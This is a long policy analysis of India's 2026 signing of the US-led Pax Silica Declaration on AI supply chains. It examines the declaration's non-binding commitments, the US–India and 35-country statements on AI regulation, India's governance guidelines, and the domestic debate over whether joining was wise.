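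Randhir Thakur, chief executive of Tata Electronics, described a supply chain that runs from minerals to silicon and an economy that depends on compute. He cited India's engineering workforce and $25 billion of investment in semiconductors. India had also produced $70 billion worth of mobile phones and exported $30 billion worth, which he saw as a base for making AI-enabled products. Micron's plant and the phone industry predate India's membership, so they are better evidence of what India brought to Pax Silica than of what it stood to gain.

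Vaishnaw told reporters that the declaration would be very important for chip design, chip manufacturing and their supply chain. In Republic World's *India and US Sign Pax Silica Declaration at AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said India was in the process of establishing ten chip plants, while IANS quoted him as saying that the ten were already established or being established. In both accounts, the first plant had yet to start commercial production.

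### How India became the tenth signatory

At the ceremony, Helberg called the declaration "a roadmap for a shared future". The declaration is a multilateral text that seven governments had signed in December, a month before Gor announced India's invitation. It names no country, contains nothing specific to India, and lacks the stages and dates one would expect in a roadmap. Republic World nonetheless took Helberg's phrase to mean a long-term strategic roadmap between India and the United States.

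The way countries join Pax Silica probably encouraged this mistake. Newcomers sign the declaration with American officials, one at a time or in small groups, so each ceremony looks like the signing of a bilateral deal. *Qatar Monthly Review January 2026* (International Media Office, Qatar, 2026) likewise describes Qatar's signing as a step towards closer bilateral cooperation with the United States. In India, a real bilateral text was on the same table, which made the confusion more likely.

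India was the tenth country to sign, after the seven founders, Qatar, which MeriTalk counted as the eighth, and the UAE.

Several reports from the day India signed give a longer list because they include Greece. Republic World and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Plugs Into Pax Silica as AI Supply Chains Realign* (2026) named the same eleven members, and The Wire also listed Greece among the signatories. But Greece did not sign until 23 June, when its ambassador in Washington, Antonis Alexandridis, signed with Helberg at the State Department, according to Naftemporiki's *Greece joins Pax Silica initiative on AI, semiconductors and critical minerals*. To Vima's report on the June ceremony lists India among the existing participants and Greece among the new ones.

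The error probably comes from an earlier agreement. In November 2025, Helberg signed an Economic Security Declaration with Greece in Athens, as To Vima reported at the time. Both Greek outlets describe that text as a basis for the later development of Pax Silica. Someone listing partners in February could reasonably have included Greece, although it had not yet signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

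### What the signatories undertake

The declaration has twelve paragraphs and just under 500 words, with its substance in the fifth to eleventh paragraphs. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) reproduces it in full. In the first three paragraphs, the signatories recognise that reliable supply chains are indispensable to their economic security, that AI is transforming the world economy, and that growth will create demand at every level of the AI supply chain. In the fourth, they declare a shared vision of closer partnership through investment security, infrastructure and incentives.

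| Subject | Verbs in the declaration | What a signatory takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of the supply chain | "encourage efforts to partner" | Approval of joint projects, with no duty to start any |
| Private companies | "believe in mobilizing", "seek" | A search for ways to use companies' strengths |
| AI developers and vendors | "support the promotion" | Approval of a shared group of trusted suppliers |
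| Excessive dependencies | "believe" | An opinion that security requires reducing them |
| Access to technology | "will endeavor to provide" | An attempt to give trusted partners access |
| Dumping and overcapacity | "understand the importance", "believe", "intend" | A plan to act, when each government thinks it appropriate |
| Investment security | "intend" | A plan to cooperate |
| Sensitive technology and critical infrastructure | "understand the importance" | Recognition that cooperation on enforcement matters |
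| Trusted networks | "seek to build and deploy" | An aim |

The declaration does not contain the word "shall", which governments normally use in agreements to create legal duties. It uses "believe", "recognize" and "understand", which only record an opinion, and "encourage" and "support", which express approval of something that others may do. "Seek" and "endeavor" describe an attempt, so a government that tried and failed would still have kept its word. "Intend" describes a plan, which a government may change.

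The signatories want partnerships on eight layers of the technology supply chain: software applications and platforms, frontier foundation models (the most advanced general-purpose AI models), communication networks, compute and semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, transport, mineral refining and processing, and energy.

The list includes refining but not mining. This emphasis is sensible because China's dominance is greater in refining than in mining, and India lacks factories more than it lacks ore. But the list is open-ended, so mining projects aren't excluded, and both Gor and Helberg spoke of mines or minerals in the ground. The declaration also doesn't mention engineers or training, even though talent was the first asset Gor and Vaishnaw named when explaining what India could offer.

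The signatories expect private industry to provide much of the money and the ideas. They look for ways to combine the strengths of important companies in different member countries. Micron's Indian plant is an example of this kind of cooperation. They also support a "shared and trusted ecosystem" of AI developers and vendors, which in practice would include many American companies. But a signatory does not promise to buy from any of them, and an Indian company could also belong to the ecosystem.

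The signatories believe that economic security requires reducing "excessive dependencies" and finding reliable suppliers committed to fair market practices. They don't define "excessive", and the declaration contains none of the caps that Helberg had discussed at the Hudson Institute. India's dependence on Chinese magnets was excessive by almost any standard, but India could leave it unchanged without breaking any commitment.

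The word "excessive" also describes the size of a dependency, not the supplier's behaviour, so read literally it could apply to India's reliance on American AI processors as well as on Chinese magnets. Washington obviously did not have its own exports in mind, and the reference to suppliers committed to fair market practices suggests it meant China. Still, India could cite the same sentence to justify developing its own chips.

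The signatories say they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of technology shaping the AI economy. This clause is the most attractive to India and one of the firmest, as it is the only place where the signatories use "will" about their own conduct. India welcomed the change of tone, because the Biden administration had placed it in the second tier for chip exports a year earlier.

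In this sentence, the signatories do not define a "trusted partner" or state that signing is enough to become one. They give no number of chips and do not promise exemption from export licences. The United States could write a new export rule and still claim that it was endeavouring to provide access.

The European Union evidently did not rely on this clause for its chip supply. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* reports that, as the EU prepared to join, the European Commission treated an EU–US joint statement of August 2025 as the guarantee of access to advanced semiconductors and planned to ask Washington to confirm it. India would similarly need a separate assurance if it wanted a firm right to buy chips.

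**Dumping and overcapacity.** The declaration devotes the most space to what it calls non-market practices, a term that usually refers to subsidies and other state support that let companies ignore costs. Overcapacity means a country's factories can make far more than buyers need, which tempts companies to dump the surplus abroad. Indian magnet makers face this risk from China's rare-earth industry.

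The signatories believe that governments should coordinate to protect private investment from this. They intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate", which presumably means that each government would use its own tariffs or anti-dumping duties in a way that supports the others. "As appropriate" lets each government decide which measures to use and when. An investor in an Indian refinery would want a guaranteed minimum price or a promise from other members to buy its output, and the declaration offers neither.

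The signatories intend to cooperate on investment security, which means checking whether a foreign investor's purchase of all or part of a company would create a security risk. They could exchange information about buyers or align their screening rules, but the declaration does not specify a method. It also does not require India to block an investor because another member has done so.

**Sensitive technology and critical infrastructure.** The signatories understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" against undue access, influence or control. The word "respective" means that each country keeps its own rules, so India does not adopt American export controls by signing. But the United States could reasonably cite this part of the declaration when asking India to help stop restricted chips from reaching a third country.

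This is a looser commitment than the promise Indian magnet importers reportedly made to China a few months earlier to keep Chinese magnets out of the United States.

The signatories seek to build and deploy "trusted information networks", including communication systems, fibre-optic cables and data centres. They do not exclude any supplier by name. Companies were already planning such infrastructure in India. Earlier in the summit, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had announced three subsea cables from India's east coast to Singapore, South Africa and Australia, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. These plans show that the aim was realistic, but not that the declaration was needed to achieve it. Pichai also welcomed Pax Silica before the signing, saying that, alongside the trade agreement, it would be a strong foundation for the US–India technology partnership, according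 to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-led Global Alliance Pax Silica on AI, Supply Chain*.

### What the declaration leaves out and how binding it is

The declaration does not mention China, but its passages on dumping, overcapacity and excessive dependencies match complaints the United States often makes about China, and most readers will have understood them that way. Leaving out the name made the text easier to sign for countries that trade heavily with China. It also lets members apply the same principles to any other supplier.

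The declaration sets no budget and commits no member to contribute money. Its closest references to finance are to "incentives" and the financial power of private industry. It has no deadlines or numerical targets, no secretariat to organise meetings or follow up on promises, no way to settle disputes, and no penalty for a member that does nothing. It also lacks a procedure for admitting new countries, which left Washington free to decide whom to invite and when.

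The European Union's preparations for joining produced the clearest official statements about the declaration's legal status. In March 2026, the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions with the Department of State* (2026) already referred to a "non-binding instrument" in its full title. Some member states, including France, wanted more clarity about how the group would work and feared that the United States might try to divide them. Agence Europe reported that the Commission, after putting questions to Washington, told member states that the declaration is "not legally binding" and does not limit the Union's freedom to regulate. India signed the same declaration, so there is no good reason to think it accepted a stronger obligation.

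The Commission also specified that joining would not affect the Union's rules on export controls and foreign investment, the two areas where the declaration comes closest to national security policy. The declaration already leaves both to national governments, so the Commission's statement was mostly a precaution against later pressure.

*Binding Without Debating* (2026), a legal analysis of the EU's entry published by Verfassungsblog, accepts that the declaration is formally non-binding but mainly argues that participation can make it hard to leave later. Members that pay into a common fund create expectations about future payments. Shared training programmes can spread American technical standards, which companies may then have to follow to take part in the supply chain. Countries outside the group may look like less reliable partners when companies decide where to buy or build.

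This is a plausible account of how a loose arrangement could become harder to leave, but it depends on programmes that members developed after India signed, including a $250 million minerals fund that was still a proposal in July. On 20 February India had not agreed to pay for anything or adopt anyone's standards. Its practical commitments would depend on which Pax Silica projects and later agreements it chose to join. Leaving was probably harder politically than practically from the start, because both governments had celebrated India's entry as proof that relations were improving.

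Because the declaration is not legally binding, it also gives India no right to demand chips, investment or help during another magnet shortage. It leaves India free to keep trading with China, but also allows Washington to restrict exports to India.

### The American and Indian accounts

American officials described the declaration in much harsher language than it contains. According to The Wire, the Pax Silica website lists reducing "coercive dependencies" as one of the group's aims, and Gor used the same phrase in New Delhi. Helberg said that friends and allies faced "daily threats of economic coercion and blackmail" and had to choose between their sovereignty and their prosperity. He said that by signing, the two countries were rejecting blackmail and weaponised dependency.

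An excessive dependency is a purchasing problem, whether or not anyone has abused it, and a country can reduce it by finding other suppliers. A coercive dependency is one the supplier uses to extract concessions. China's demand that Indian magnet buyers keep their supplies away from the United States would fit that description. Washington's use of tariffs to press India over Russian oil arguably would too, although neither Gor nor Helberg meant that.

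The declaration that the seven founders of Pax Silica signed in December 2025 refers to "excessive dependencies". This is milder than the Athens declaration of a month earlier, in which the United States and Greece undertook to address "coercive dependencies and single-points of failure", according to To Vima. The wording Greece had accepted was probably too pointed for a group that included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia, which all do a great deal of business with China. India therefore joined on terms that other cautious governments had already accepted.

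Indian officials kept closer to the declaration's tone. The foreign ministry called the signings a milestone in relations with the United States and mentioned resilient supply chains, critical minerals, trusted compute and AI innovation. Vaishnaw attributed India's entry to its large talent pool and to a foreign policy that had earned other countries' trust. He also described the benefits for India's electronics industry and young people. In their widely quoted remarks from the day, neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan mentioned blackmail, coercion or an adversary.

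Both governments had practical reasons for their choice of words. Helberg and Gor wanted to present Pax Silica as an answer to a threat, which made India's decision look like a gain for the American side. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) similarly described the decision as aligning India closely with Washington's supply-chain efforts during growing competition with China. India still needed Chinese licences for some of its magnets, and its policy of strategic autonomy required it to avoid joining a campaign against Beijing. Vaishnaw could defend the declaration at home as industrial policy without taking a public position on China.

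Gor seemed aware of this sensitivity. He praised India's determination "to chart your own course" and said that Pax Silica would strengthen its sovereignty. But he also contrasted innovation in Bangalore and Silicon Valley with "surveillance states" that use technology to control their people, and ended by saying that the two countries had chosen to win. Indian critics of the signing would argue that it weakened India's sovereignty.

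The two governments also differed over what holds the group together, although some of their descriptions overlapped. Krishnan spoke of "trusted partners who share our values", and Gor spoke similarly of freedom. Informatics' *International eGov Update July 2026* (2026), an Indian government newsletter, later described the aim as "democratically governed technology ecosystems". But the declaration does not contain the words "values" or "democracy", and in its last paragraph the signatories base their partnership on trust, complementary technology and shared interests. A promise of democratic governance would have been hard to defend with Qatar and the UAE as members.

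Helberg's remarks on this point were closer to the declaration than Gor's or Krishnan's. On the day India signed, he described the members as countries that had realised shared supply chains are "more binding than shared ideology", according to Asianet Newsable.

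## The US–India statement on AI regulation and its 35-country version

The Pax Silica Declaration has almost nothing on how governments should regulate AI, which India and the United States covered in a joint statement in February. Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026) reproduces the full statement, which is about 500 words long. The drafters could be much blunter than in the declaration because they had only two governments to satisfy. Four months later, 35 governments signed a milder version of the statement.

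### What the two governments agreed

The two sides first link the declaration's principles to their existing arrangements, including TRUST and COMPACT, a framework for military, commercial and technological cooperation that Trump and Modi launched at the same meeting in February 2025. They then name three priorities.

Both governments "pledge to adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes" that advance technological innovation and promote investment. "Pledge" is the firmest verb in the statement; elsewhere the governments only "aim", "plan", "seek", "endeavor" or "intend". Mainstreaming these regimes presumably means making them the normal approach across government, so that a health or finance regulator would follow them as well as the IT ministry. The governments want builders, coders, creators and startups, and the platforms they use, to be able to test, deploy and scale AI rapidly.

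The US and Indian governments don't define which rules advance innovation, name any law for repeal, or exclude any type of regulation. A ministry that wanted compulsory safety tests could argue that the tests help the industry because hospitals and banks buy more AI when they trust it. It would therefore be hard to prove that either country had broken the pledge. The pledge is more likely to be useful in lobbying, since a company opposed to a new Indian AI law could quote it to ministers, and so could an American trade negotiator.

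The second priority is the physical supply chain. The governments plan to deepen cooperation under Pax Silica and explore joint projects, including research, on energy infrastructure, critical minerals, skilled workforces and trusted semiconductor production. Unlike the declaration, the statement mentions skilled workers, but it does not specify any project, location or budget.

Under the heading of free enterprise, the governments want the private sector to drive AI development. They will try to make cross-border venture capital investment and research partnerships easier. They also intend to help companies invest in data centres and to "cooperate on development and access to compute and processors for AI".

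India probably valued that last phrase most. It is more specific than the declaration's clause on access to technology because it mentions processors, which India has to import. But an intention to cooperate does not oblige the US Commerce Department to approve any export licence. The statement also gives no number of chips to compare with the ceiling of about 50,000 in the withdrawn Biden rule.

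### The argument about failing to lead

The two governments say they want to move "beyond the paralysis of fear". They say the free world faces a significant risk from "the failure to lead" in AI, not from the technology's progress. NDTV reported this as the greatest risk, which is stronger than the statement's wording, but it is the only risk in the statement. The word "safety" does not appear.

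The governments give no reasons for the belief, but the usual argument is that AI will change economies and armies whoever develops it. If democracies slow their own companies down, the argument goes, rivals will catch up, set the technical standards and supply the models that other countries use to run their public services. Other countries would then have no need to follow the rules of a country that has fallen behind, however good those rules are. Helberg took this view in June, when he said that the future of AI "will not be determined by who regulates first" but by who builds first and builds the most, as quoted by Patel (2026) in *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*.

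Supporters of binding rules disagree. At the time of the New Delhi summit, they included UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who was calling for a global framework with shared standards and monitoring, according to the news site Common Dreams.

The best reply accepts that leadership matters but denies that it removes the dangers. A model that helps criminals break into a power grid is just as harmful if an American company built it. If developers lose control of a very capable system, it will probably happen first in the leading country. Competition makes both problems worse, because a company that spends months on testing loses ground to one that doesn't. Companies are therefore least likely to keep voluntary promises when the race is closest. A rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of being careful, and the same reasoning applies between countries. Governments that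 tell their companies that coming second would be a disaster encourage them to take the risks that the February statement leaves out.

China might not follow the rules, and rival governments would find it hard to check each other's laboratories. If the rules bound only the democracies, they would lose their lead without making the world much safer. This is a serious objection to any plan to halt or sharply slow AI development. It is a weaker objection to domestic safety rules, since India and the United States could require the same tests of every model sold in their markets, including Chinese ones. American aircraft and drug makers became world leaders under strict mandatory safety rules, so a country can regulate an industry and still lead it.

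A lead also gives less protection when other countries can quickly copy or download what the leader has. Reuters reported in Taipei Times (2026) that, by August, Chinese models with freely downloadable weights were gaining rapidly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and that AI could hack computer systems autonomously. Countries need defences against such attacks whoever is ahead.

The argument also fits the United States better than India, which had no company among the leading AI developers. If the free world led in AI, the leaders would in practice be American companies. India's more immediate risk was becoming dependent on their models and then losing access to them.

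### How the statement changed for 35 signatories

The multilateral version dates from the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington on 25–26 June. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the full text as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Pax Silica had 24 member countries by then, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), so about ten of the signatories, perhaps more, were not members. The drafters kept the February statement's structure and many of its sentences, so their changes are easy to trace.

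| Subject | February statement | June statement |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | "pledge to adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes" | "support the adoption of policies and frameworks" |
| General approach | "global" and "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation" | "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation for our mutual prosperity" |
| Fear and risk | "paralysis of fear"; "failure to lead" | Both phrases removed |
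| People to empower | "builders, coders, creators, startups" | "builders, startups, workers, citizens, communities" |
| Research on supply chains | "exploring joint initiatives" | "joint R&D initiatives" |
| Exports | Nothing | "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" |
| Computing power | "development and access to compute and processors" | "expand access to AI compute" |
| Models | "AI models" | "trusted AI models", both open and closed-source |
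| Shared values | "freedom, openness, and the rule of law" | "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law" |

The new wording on regulation weakens the commitment in two ways. First, governments only express approval when they support the adoption of a policy, whereas pledging to adopt a regime is a promise about their own laws. Second, "regulatory regimes" suggests laws and the agencies that enforce them, but "policies and frameworks" could mean a voluntary code or a research subsidy. A signatory could keep all its existing AI laws, or pass stricter ones, without contradicting the June statement.

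The growth of the group probably explains the change. Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union had just joined Pax Silica, and the EU has a binding AI Act with large fines. A European government that pledged to mainstream innovation-friendly regulation would have faced questions about whether it planned to abandon the Act.

The signatories of the June statement want a "pro-growth regulatory environment", but they don't mention or reject strict regulation. Some descriptions overstate their position. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulations.

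Removing "paralysis of fear" and "unapologetically friendly" changed no obligations, but the phrases had treated caution as a weakness. Without them, a government with strict safety laws could sign without criticising itself. Removing the word "global" also meant that the signatories no longer offered their approach as a model for everyone else. Helberg kept the earlier tone in his speech, saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

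The February statement listed the people regulation should empower, most of them in the technology business. The June list adds workers, citizens and communities. Trade unions can quote this, but the signatories promise workers no retraining, consultation or protection against dismissal. A smaller edit to the same sentence may matter more. In February the governments wanted people to "scale rapidly to build secure and trusted AI ecosystems", which seems to treat security as a result of speed. The June signatories dropped "rapidly" and want people to scale ecosystems that are already secure and trusted.

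The supply chain passage became slightly firmer, since the signatories plan joint research without first "exploring" it. They also left out the reference to Pax Silica, which would have been awkward for countries outside the group.

The promise to look for ways to export AI technology together is new. It builds on the American export campaign that Trump ordered in July 2025, but the word "our" means that other signatories could be suppliers too. An Indian software company might, for example, sell a health or payments application in Africa that runs on American chips and models. This would suit India better than being only a customer. However, the signatories commit only to exploring opportunities and do not settle how they would share contracts or profits.

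India got less on computing power in June than in February. The February statement mentioned access to processors, which suggests that Indian companies could buy the chips and run them themselves. The June version refers to expanding access to compute, which a country can do by renting time in an American company's cloud. It also drops cooperation on developing compute. Washington was probably reluctant to mention processors to 35 countries at once, because many of them would have asked for export licences.

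**Open and closed models.** A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers reach it over the internet. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines. By including both, the signatories avoid favouring the American companies that sell closed models. Open models are useful to a country worried about losing access, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that an Indian hospital runs on its own computers. But the signatories support only "trusted" models, and they don't define the word. Chinese President Xi Jinping had been promoting his country's open-weight models as a challenge to American influence, so the US government is unlikely to count those as trusted.

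The February text also refers to democracy several times, and ends by describing the world's oldest and largest democracies as standing together. The June text omits all of these references, presumably to accommodate members such as Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan.

### India's signature and what it adds

India also signed the June statement. *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency PTI in Deccan Chronicle, includes India among the 35 countries. According to MLex, the State Department published the complete list of signatories on the same day, 26 June. The text on the Japanese ministry's website does not list the signatories. The National's list of 21 participants includes India, but it covers membership of Pax Silica rather than signatories of the statement.

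The June signatories did not replace or amend the February statement, so India's pledge to the United States on regulation remains stronger than the one it shares with the wider group, and India can still cite the American promise on processors. If the two governments disagree about an Indian AI law, American officials will naturally quote the February wording.

The June statement was mainly intended as a signal. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said it would "send a clear message to the world" that free-market nations were ready to advance AI together, according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of ORF America supports the initiative but notes criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. He warns that it will lose ground if partners see no clear benefits.

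The State Department later drafted a letter telling all 35 signatories that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations, according to the Reuters report in Taipei Times. An American official made clear that this meant the AI cooperation organisation China had launched in July. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. The June statement does not mention staying out of other organisations. Although the draft letter was undated and internal, it suggests that the United States may treat signing a loosely worded statement as a promise of loyalty.

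### India's own guidelines

India had largely settled its approach to regulation before it made the February pledge. On 5 November 2025 the electronics and IT ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines, drafted by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The committee advised against a separate AI law for now. It thought existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights could deal with most harms, and that the government should amend them where it found gaps. Otherwise, it relied mainly on voluntary measures by companies.

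One of the guidelines' seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", is that responsible innovation should come before caution when other things are equal. This is close to the February pledge, so India gave up little freedom by signing. The phrase "paralysis of fear" was probably a criticism of Europe and the Biden administration, since neither Modi's government nor Trump's was reluctant to promote AI.

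But the guidelines are more balanced than the statement. Their other principles include fairness, accountability and safety. The committee recommended a national database of AI incidents and wanted legal responsibility to depend on a company's role and the level of risk. It proposed a group to coordinate policy between ministries, with advice from technical experts and India's AI Safety Institute. It also took seriously the dangers of malicious use and losing control of AI systems.

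The February pledge excludes none of these measures, so the two documents are compatible. But the statement alone gives a misleading idea of Indian policy. The committee saw safety measures as a condition for using AI widely, whereas the two governments mentioned security and trust only as qualities of the ecosystems they hoped to build.

### The summit declaration and Kratsios's speech

The summit's own declaration is easy to confuse with the other texts from that week. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported 86 countries when the text came out on 21 February, so a few must have endorsed it later.

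The participants agreed that AI's benefits should reach all of humanity. They called for affordable access to AI resources and supported open-source applications "where appropriate". On security, they recognised the importance of voluntary industry measures and of policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. In most of the remaining text, they took note of projects such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools for testing whether systems are trustworthy. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and "safety" and "risk" do not appear. Dawn reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

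On regulation, the summit declaration is about as permissive as the US–India statement, but its goals are different. India and the United States wanted the free world to lead in AI and planned to share processors with each other. The summit participants wanted every country to be able to develop and use AI, and quoted a Sanskrit phrase meaning that the world is one family. India endorsed both texts in the same week. Neither is binding, so it didn't have to reconcile them. It could ask Washington for chips while presenting itself to poorer countries as a champion of wider access.

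The American endorsement was more surprising. On 20 February Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who led the US delegation and witnessed India's signing, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said AI adoption could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and centralised control. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that governance had to be local because it should serve particular people's needs. Common Dreams concluded that the United States would apparently not endorse the declaration.

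The United States endorsed the declaration anyway, although it had not endorsed the statement from the previous year's summit in Paris. The think tank Brookings found this noteworthy because the administration had criticised multilateral organisations and withdrawn from several of them. The most likely explanation is that the declaration creates no regulator, standard or inspections, and so contains none of the governance that Kratsios rejects. Vaishnaw had told reporters that he wanted as many endorsers as possible, and the declaration's repeated use of "voluntary" probably helped.

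Kratsios wanted governments to update existing rules and to regulate AI by sector and by use, because companies invest more confidently when they know what the law requires. According to Brookings, he called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a necessity and said the administration was working with Congress on a national framework. His approach is quite close to India's guidelines, which also start from existing law. In either system, the banking regulator would oversee a bank's use of AI to approve loans.

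Kratsios's position is harder to reconcile with the February statement. The two governments wanted a "global approach" to AI, and NDTV reported that analysts saw the partnership as an alternative template for global AI governance. The United States was evidently willing to coordinate national rules through agreements with its partners, as long as the rules favoured innovation and no international body supervised them. If India decided its own people needed a strict AI law, that would be local governance in Kratsios's sense, but the US government could complain that it broke the February pledge.

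### Changes in the rules since February

India tightened one set of AI rules on the day it signed. The electronics and IT ministry had amended its rules for online platforms on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect on 20 February. Platforms must now label AI-generated images, audio and video, and remove unlawful material within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36 hours. The ministry dropped an earlier proposal that labels cover at least a tenth of an image.

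These duties fit awkwardly with a pledge to help platforms scale rapidly, and the three-hour deadline is especially hard on small companies. But the rules mainly control what people publish, not who may train or sell an AI model, and they follow the November guidelines' recommendation to amend existing laws to deal with specific harms. Licensing AI developers would contradict the pledge much more clearly. Indian officials showed little interest in licensing at the June summit, where Krishnan said that the benefits of AI came from using it in manufacturing, farming, health care and education.

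The pledge was consistent with the Trump administration's efforts to limit AI regulation by individual states. In December 2025 Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, after Republicans in Congress failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters argue that companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Critics reply that blocking state laws before Congress passes a replacement leaves the public with less protection.

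The United States, however, restricted exports of some AI models. In June 2026, the month of the second summit, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The National. The order covered companies in Bangalore and Indian citizens working in California. Anthropic said the department was worried that someone might compromise the models and misuse them.

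The order did not strictly break the February statement, because the United States had promised to cooperate on access to compute and processors, not to supply particular models. But it plainly went against the spirit of the statement, in which both governments promised to help startups deploy AI quickly. A State Department representative defended the order by saying that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". Helberg said the United States had been careful about releasing its most advanced models so that friends and partners would not be attacked or compromised.

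That is a reasonable ground for caution, and it supports the critics of the February statement. In June, American officials treated the advance of AI as a danger in its own right, even though an American company was in the lead, and responded with binding restrictions.

In bilateral talks during the summit, Indian officials raised the concern that sudden export restrictions could cut off AI systems that Indian public services had come to depend on. According to Patel, Krishnan told the South China Morning Post that the Americans had given an understanding that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance."

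Krishnan's account is the only public evidence of this promise. The promise covers only technology that India already has, so the United States could honour it and still withhold the next generation of models. Krishnan also said that countries should avoid depending too much on any one source of technology, and that the Americans had acknowledged the point.

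## The dispute over whether India should have joined

Krishnan warned in June against depending too much on any one source of technology, a point Indian analysts had been making for months. On 6 February, two weeks before the signing, Lele (2026) wrote for the defence think tank IDSA that Pax Silica was an attractive way to reduce India's dependence on Chinese minerals. But Lele worried more about technologically advanced countries pressuring India over AI, and wanted the government to make sure joining would not limit its dealings with China or Russia.

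Supporters and critics of the signing mostly accept both parts of this argument but disagree about which dependence is more dangerous. Some doubt that a non-binding declaration will much affect either.

### Access, influence and investment

Krishnan's case for joining was about access. According to Ahmad's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026), he told a newspaper that no country would dominate every part of the value chain, so India needed a large enough part of it "to make sure that we cannot be ignored". Vaishnaw told the news agency ANI that chip supplies could be weaponised, but did not say by whom.

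Syed Akbaruddin, India's former permanent representative at the UN, was blunter. Ahmad quotes him warning that supply-chain coalitions can become tools of power and that in a crisis "insiders get protected first". On this view, India should join even if it would prefer a world without such groups, because the group exists and outsiders will be worse off. The argument's weak point is its assumption that members would share scarce supplies with each other, which the declaration does not promise.

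Other supporters emphasise influence. Subimal Bhattacharjee, a technology policy adviser, told Arab News in *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026) that India had gained a place among the countries that will shape the AI order. Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bangalore, told the same outlet that India would have earned money from AI without joining, but that membership also gives it influence. The June statement is an early test of that influence, and the result is mixed because India gained a clause on joint exports but lost the mention of processors.

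Kotasthane thinks India's engineers are its quickest route to leverage. In Takshashila Institution's *Investigating the Potential of Pax Silica* (2026), an interview he first gave to the magazine of the US Embassy in New Delhi, he estimates that India has a fifth of the world's chip designers, about 30,000 people who design nearly 3,000 chips a year. The United States expects to be short of 300,000 engineers and 90,000 technicians by 2030. He admits that the main weakness in India's position is that its companies own little of the resulting intellectual property. In a dispute, the countries where it is registered could stop Indian firms from using it.

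Even the critics expect some benefit to investment. Bharat Bhushan, a New Delhi journalist who opposes the signing, accepts that American technology companies may now find India more attractive. RSIS argued in January that India's gains would depend on its own financial incentives and regulatory reforms as well as on American intentions. This seems right, since a company deciding where to put a factory will care more about subsidies, power supply and customs rules than about a declaration.

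### Dependence on the United States

Desai, a fellow at the India Foundation in New Delhi, warns in *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework* that India could replace its dependence on China with dependence on the West. Desai describes a "subcontractor trap" in which India supplies engineers, data and customers while Western companies keep the intellectual property, the advanced factories and the best design work. Bhushan, in The Asian Age's *Insurance At The Cost Of Strategic Autonomy*, makes the same objection and adds that nothing protects a member whose relations with Washington worsen, so India could lose access when it most needs it.

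A commentary in The Wire, *Has India walked into a trap by joining a US-led AI alliance*, goes further and treats Pax Silica as a sales campaign. It cites a State Department "concierge service" that Helberg said would turn American diplomats into "business development officers for American AI".

Some evidence supports the subcontractor worry. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026), foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia that sell packages of American AI under the Commerce Department's export programme. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced an initiative to bring partner countries' companies into the American AI stack, but the department's March guidance did not mention it. The American order in June that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models supports Bhushan's point even more strongly, because Washington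 withdrew access without any quarrel with India.

The best reply is that India already had this dependence. Its data centres ran on Nvidia and Google processors before February, and would have continued to if Modi's government had refused to sign. *The silicon shackle*, an opinion piece in The Pioneer, argues that India will find autonomy in "the local server rack" and not in an alliance's communiqué. But for now, a server rack in India would contain imported chips. Desai makes the more practical proposal that India use Pax Silica to acquire skills and technology, buy from several partners, and keep control of export rules and digital regulation.

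Some of the critics' claims go well beyond the declaration. Bhushan writes that the first signatories agreed to align their technology with American standards and to accept oversight of chips and supply chains. The declaration contains no standards or oversight. He and Desai both fear that members could gain access to sensitive data about India's electricity grid, such as peak loads and weak points. The signatories did list energy as an area for partnership, but they created no system for monitoring one another's grids. Bhushan fairly says that this danger depends on later coalition standards. India could refuse those standards, although it might then lose a place in a project.

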